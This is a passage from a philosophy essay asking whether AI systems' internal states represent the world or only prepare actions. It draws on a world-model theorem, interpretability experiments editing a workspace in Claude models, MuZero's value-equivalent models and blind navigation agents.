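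Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem fails for agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but its choices don't reveal how likely any action is to succeed. The theorem applies to systems that can pursue many different goals, each with several steps. Brooks's can-collecting robot had a single task, and so does a fielder catching a ball, so the theorem doesn't count against an action-oriented reading of either.

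### Recoverable from behavior or represented inside?

The theorem shows that the probability that the door will open is in such an agent's policy, the complete rule that assigns an action to each situation and goal. This doesn't show that the agent represents the probability, because we extracted it by comparing the robot's answers to many different questions. The robot answers one question at a time and may never combine those answers, so it may have no internal state that stands for 0.3.

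The proof requires competence only at a small set of n either-or choices, not at all goals. A robot could meet that requirement with a short table that lists "left" or "right" for each value of k. We could work out the probability from the table, but nothing in the robot would calculate with that probability. On a functional account, the table's entries are at most instructions to turn left or right.

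A lookup table becomes much less plausible when an agent also handles a huge range of other goals, for the reasons Poldrack gave about images. Something in the agent must then generate the right choices. We can't tell from behavior alone whether it does so through states that stand for the probabilities. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its model, or whether the agent plans with it.

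They are more doubtful about interventions than the evidence warrants. They warn that the argument from editing experiments may be circular, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to an edited state already assumes that it has a causal model. But researchers can make the edit without assuming this and see what happens. Sometimes the predicted change doesn't occur, as with the robot arm whose movements stayed the same when researchers edited its decoded progress.

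### One state for many questions

The best evidence of reuse comes from Anthropic's work on its own language models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, draw on a theory of the brain in which information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many specialized processes can read. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, questioned the researchers while they were writing their report. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the report changed partly in response.

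To find such a workspace, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects what the model outputs later:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h].

Here h is the residual stream at that layer and one position in the text, and h_final is the last layer's residual stream at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h affects h_final, and E averages this effect over positions and 1,000 texts. Combining J with the model's final step, which turns activations into word scores, gives one direction for each vocabulary word. Activity along a word's direction makes the model more disposed to output that word at some point, though not necessarily next.

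The researchers then swapped the activity along two of these directions and left everything else unchanged. The model normally answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word "spider". When the researchers swapped the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in the smallest model and 70% in two larger ones.

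The model apparently used the animal to compute the answer, because swapping the intermediate concept (the animal) took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer directly. If the direction for "ant" simply contained some of the direction for "6", both swaps would work at the same depth.

Reuse requires the same edit to work for several questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap put the predicted answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept had been only weakly active along its direction, so the model may handle some of these questions in another way.

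The researchers also constructed a probe direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations, then split it into a part that lies in the workspace and a part that doesn't. The workspace part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping that part alone redirected 61% of answers, while swapping the much larger remainder redirected 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the change from re-entering the workspace. Most of the probe direction therefore had little effect of its own on this kind of reasoning.

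### When the state and the output come apart

In another experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. When the model was partway through writing "crookedly", the direction for "orange" was the most active at several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" became active and then, in later layers, "seven". The activity switched to the next part of the word that the model was copying only in the last few layers. The earlier activity did not prepare anything that the copying task required.

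Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions that make words more likely, so, as they recognize, their method partly guarantees that the workspace influences the words the model produces. It doesn't guarantee that the model can use the same directions for arithmetic or geography. The method is also limited to concepts that the vocabulary expresses in a single token, and the researchers consider its picture of the workspace only approximate.

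The workspace doesn't control everything the model does. In one test, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while the model read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
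| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted into the passage | Yes | Yes |

The model must have some information that the language is Spanish when it continues the passage, but it doesn't get this information from the directions the researchers edited. The same happened when it continued a text with lines of roughly equal length. It broke lines in the right places while no number directions were active, and editing those directions didn't change where the breaks fell. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number directions became active, and editing them changed the answer.

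These cases are promising for an action-oriented reading because the model seems to keep some information in a form that serves one routine job. But the edits show only that this job doesn't depend on the workspace. To find out whether the states behind that job describe the length of a line or merely prepare a line break, someone would have to identify and edit those states.

### Models built around reward

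Some systems are action-oriented by design. MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games at a high level, plans with a learned model of its environment. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes the system's three parts. The first turns the current situation into an internal state. The second takes that state and a possible action and produces the next internal state and a predicted reward. The third predicts, from any internal state, which actions the system will prefer and how much reward will follow.

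Training compares these predictions with actual rewards and with the results of MuZero's own planning. It does not require the internal state to match the next image or board. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets this kind of training as a search for a value-equivalent model, one that predicts the right total reward for a given set of policies, even if it gets other things wrong.

Suppose an agent can encounter two crossings, A and B. Turning right earns 1 point at either crossing, while turning left earns 5 points at A and loses 5 at B. If the agent always turns right, a model that treats A and B as the same state predicts its rewards perfectly. But the model must also predict the same reward for turning left at both crossings, so it will be wrong by at least 5 points at one of them. A model can therefore predict the rewards of the agent's current behavior and still be useless for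 evaluating a change in that behavior.

Jinke He and colleagues tested whether MuZero has this weakness. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the model's predicted total reward with the true total, giving later rewards less weight. MuZero's predictions were generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and they became worse the more a policy differed from the one that collected the training data. This limits how much MuZero can improve by planning. In practice, its planning favors actions it already tends to choose, for which the model is more accurate.

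An action-oriented reading predicts this, but so do other explanations. A model trained to reproduce images would also do worse with actions that were rare in its training data. MuZero's objective is a better reason to accept the reading, because it doesn't train the model to distinguish situations that have the same consequences for reward. Even so, the model's internal states may contain other information that a probe could decode, because networks often retain information their task doesn't require.

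MuZero's ability to plan also doesn't settle whether an action-oriented reading holds, because it looks several moves ahead through states that were not trained to describe a board. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) combines planning with Gibson's affordances. It defines an affordance as a pair of a state and an action, where taking the action in that state has nearly the intended result. On a grid, every square affords moving left except those beside the left wall. An agent can then learn a partial model that covers only such pairs. Leaving out more pairs reduces what the agent has to learn, but may also rule out good plans.

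In *GrASP* (Veeriah, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), an agent learns a few actions worth considering in each state and uses a value-equivalent model to look ahead through only those actions. On several control tasks, it often learned from less data than agents that don't plan. A system can thus plan successfully even though its training only requires its internal states to capture what matters for action and reward.

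Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues more generally that a good state for prediction needn't be a good state for control. A state might predict every future image but leave out a distinction that affects reward, or it might contain everything needed to choose actions but too little to predict the next image. Which kind of state a system has depends heavily on what its training required. MuZero maximizes a single reward in each game, so Richens and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect a full model of the game in its policy.

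### Maps in blind agents

Wijmans and colleagues reported a more disputed case in 2023. They trained blind agents to reach a goal in simulated houses. Each agent sensed only its own motion and was given the goal's position relative to its starting point. The agents succeeded in about 95% of attempts in new houses, relying on a memory of roughly the last 1,000 steps. From that memory, the researchers could decode a map of where the agent could and couldn't walk.

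A second agent received the first agent's final memory after being trained to use such memories, and it took shortcuts that the first had not taken. This is good evidence that the memory contains spatial information in a usable format, but not that the first agent used a map, since the second agent was trained separately to read the memory.

Enactivists can explain the first agent's success differently. The agents often followed walls, and an agent can solve many of these tasks with a simple routine: head for the goal and follow any obstacle in the way. This routine still needs some memory, for example to avoid going around the same obstacle again. A record of past positions would be enough, and a decoder could turn it into a partial map, because any place the agent has visited must be free of obstacles. Wijmans and colleagues also found that the memory largely omitted detours, as we would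 expect if it kept only what helped the agent reach its goal.

Researchers could decide between these explanations by editing the first agent's memory to add a wall to the decoded map, in a place the agent has not yet revisited. An agent that uses the map should change its route before reaching that place, while one that only follows walls should carry on until it bumps into something.

### Which results the enactivist replies can explain

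Enactivists can say that a decoded map is a by-product of skilled behavior. That reply is reasonable for the blind agents, where the main evidence is that something other than the agent itself can read its memory. It doesn't work for the Sokoban agent or the countries in Claude's workspace, because editing those internal states changed the behavior in the predicted way.

Their other reply is that plans are still preparations for action. This fits the Sokoban case well, since the decoded states concern the agent's own steps and the pushes that follow from them. The planned rhyme is likewise a word that the model is preparing to write. A moderate enactivist can therefore accept both results and still hold that the states are action-oriented.

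A moderate enactivist has to give up the idea that these systems need only respond to their surroundings as they act. The Sokoban agent improved its plan while the board stayed the same and gave it no new information, and its decoded route sometimes included pushes that it later abandoned and never made. Clark and Toribio's criterion picks out this kind of dependence on things that are merely possible. A radical enactivist could still deny that these states have content, but only on the general grounds that no experiment can test.

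The workspace results are harder to describe as preparation. The direction for "ant" disposes the model to say "ant", so an enactivist might call it a preparation for speech. But inserting it made the model say "6". The model used the state as information about which animal was in question, and the disposition to say the animal's name doesn't explain that answer.

The enactivist could reply that the state prepares many responses at once, including "6" when the question is about legs. For "China", these would include responses about its capital, language and continent. They are all correct answers about China, but treating them only as actions doesn't explain why one state prepares them all. With this many uses, describing the state as being about China is simpler than listing what it prepares the model to say, and it also lets researchers predict the model's answers to questions they haven't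 yet asked.
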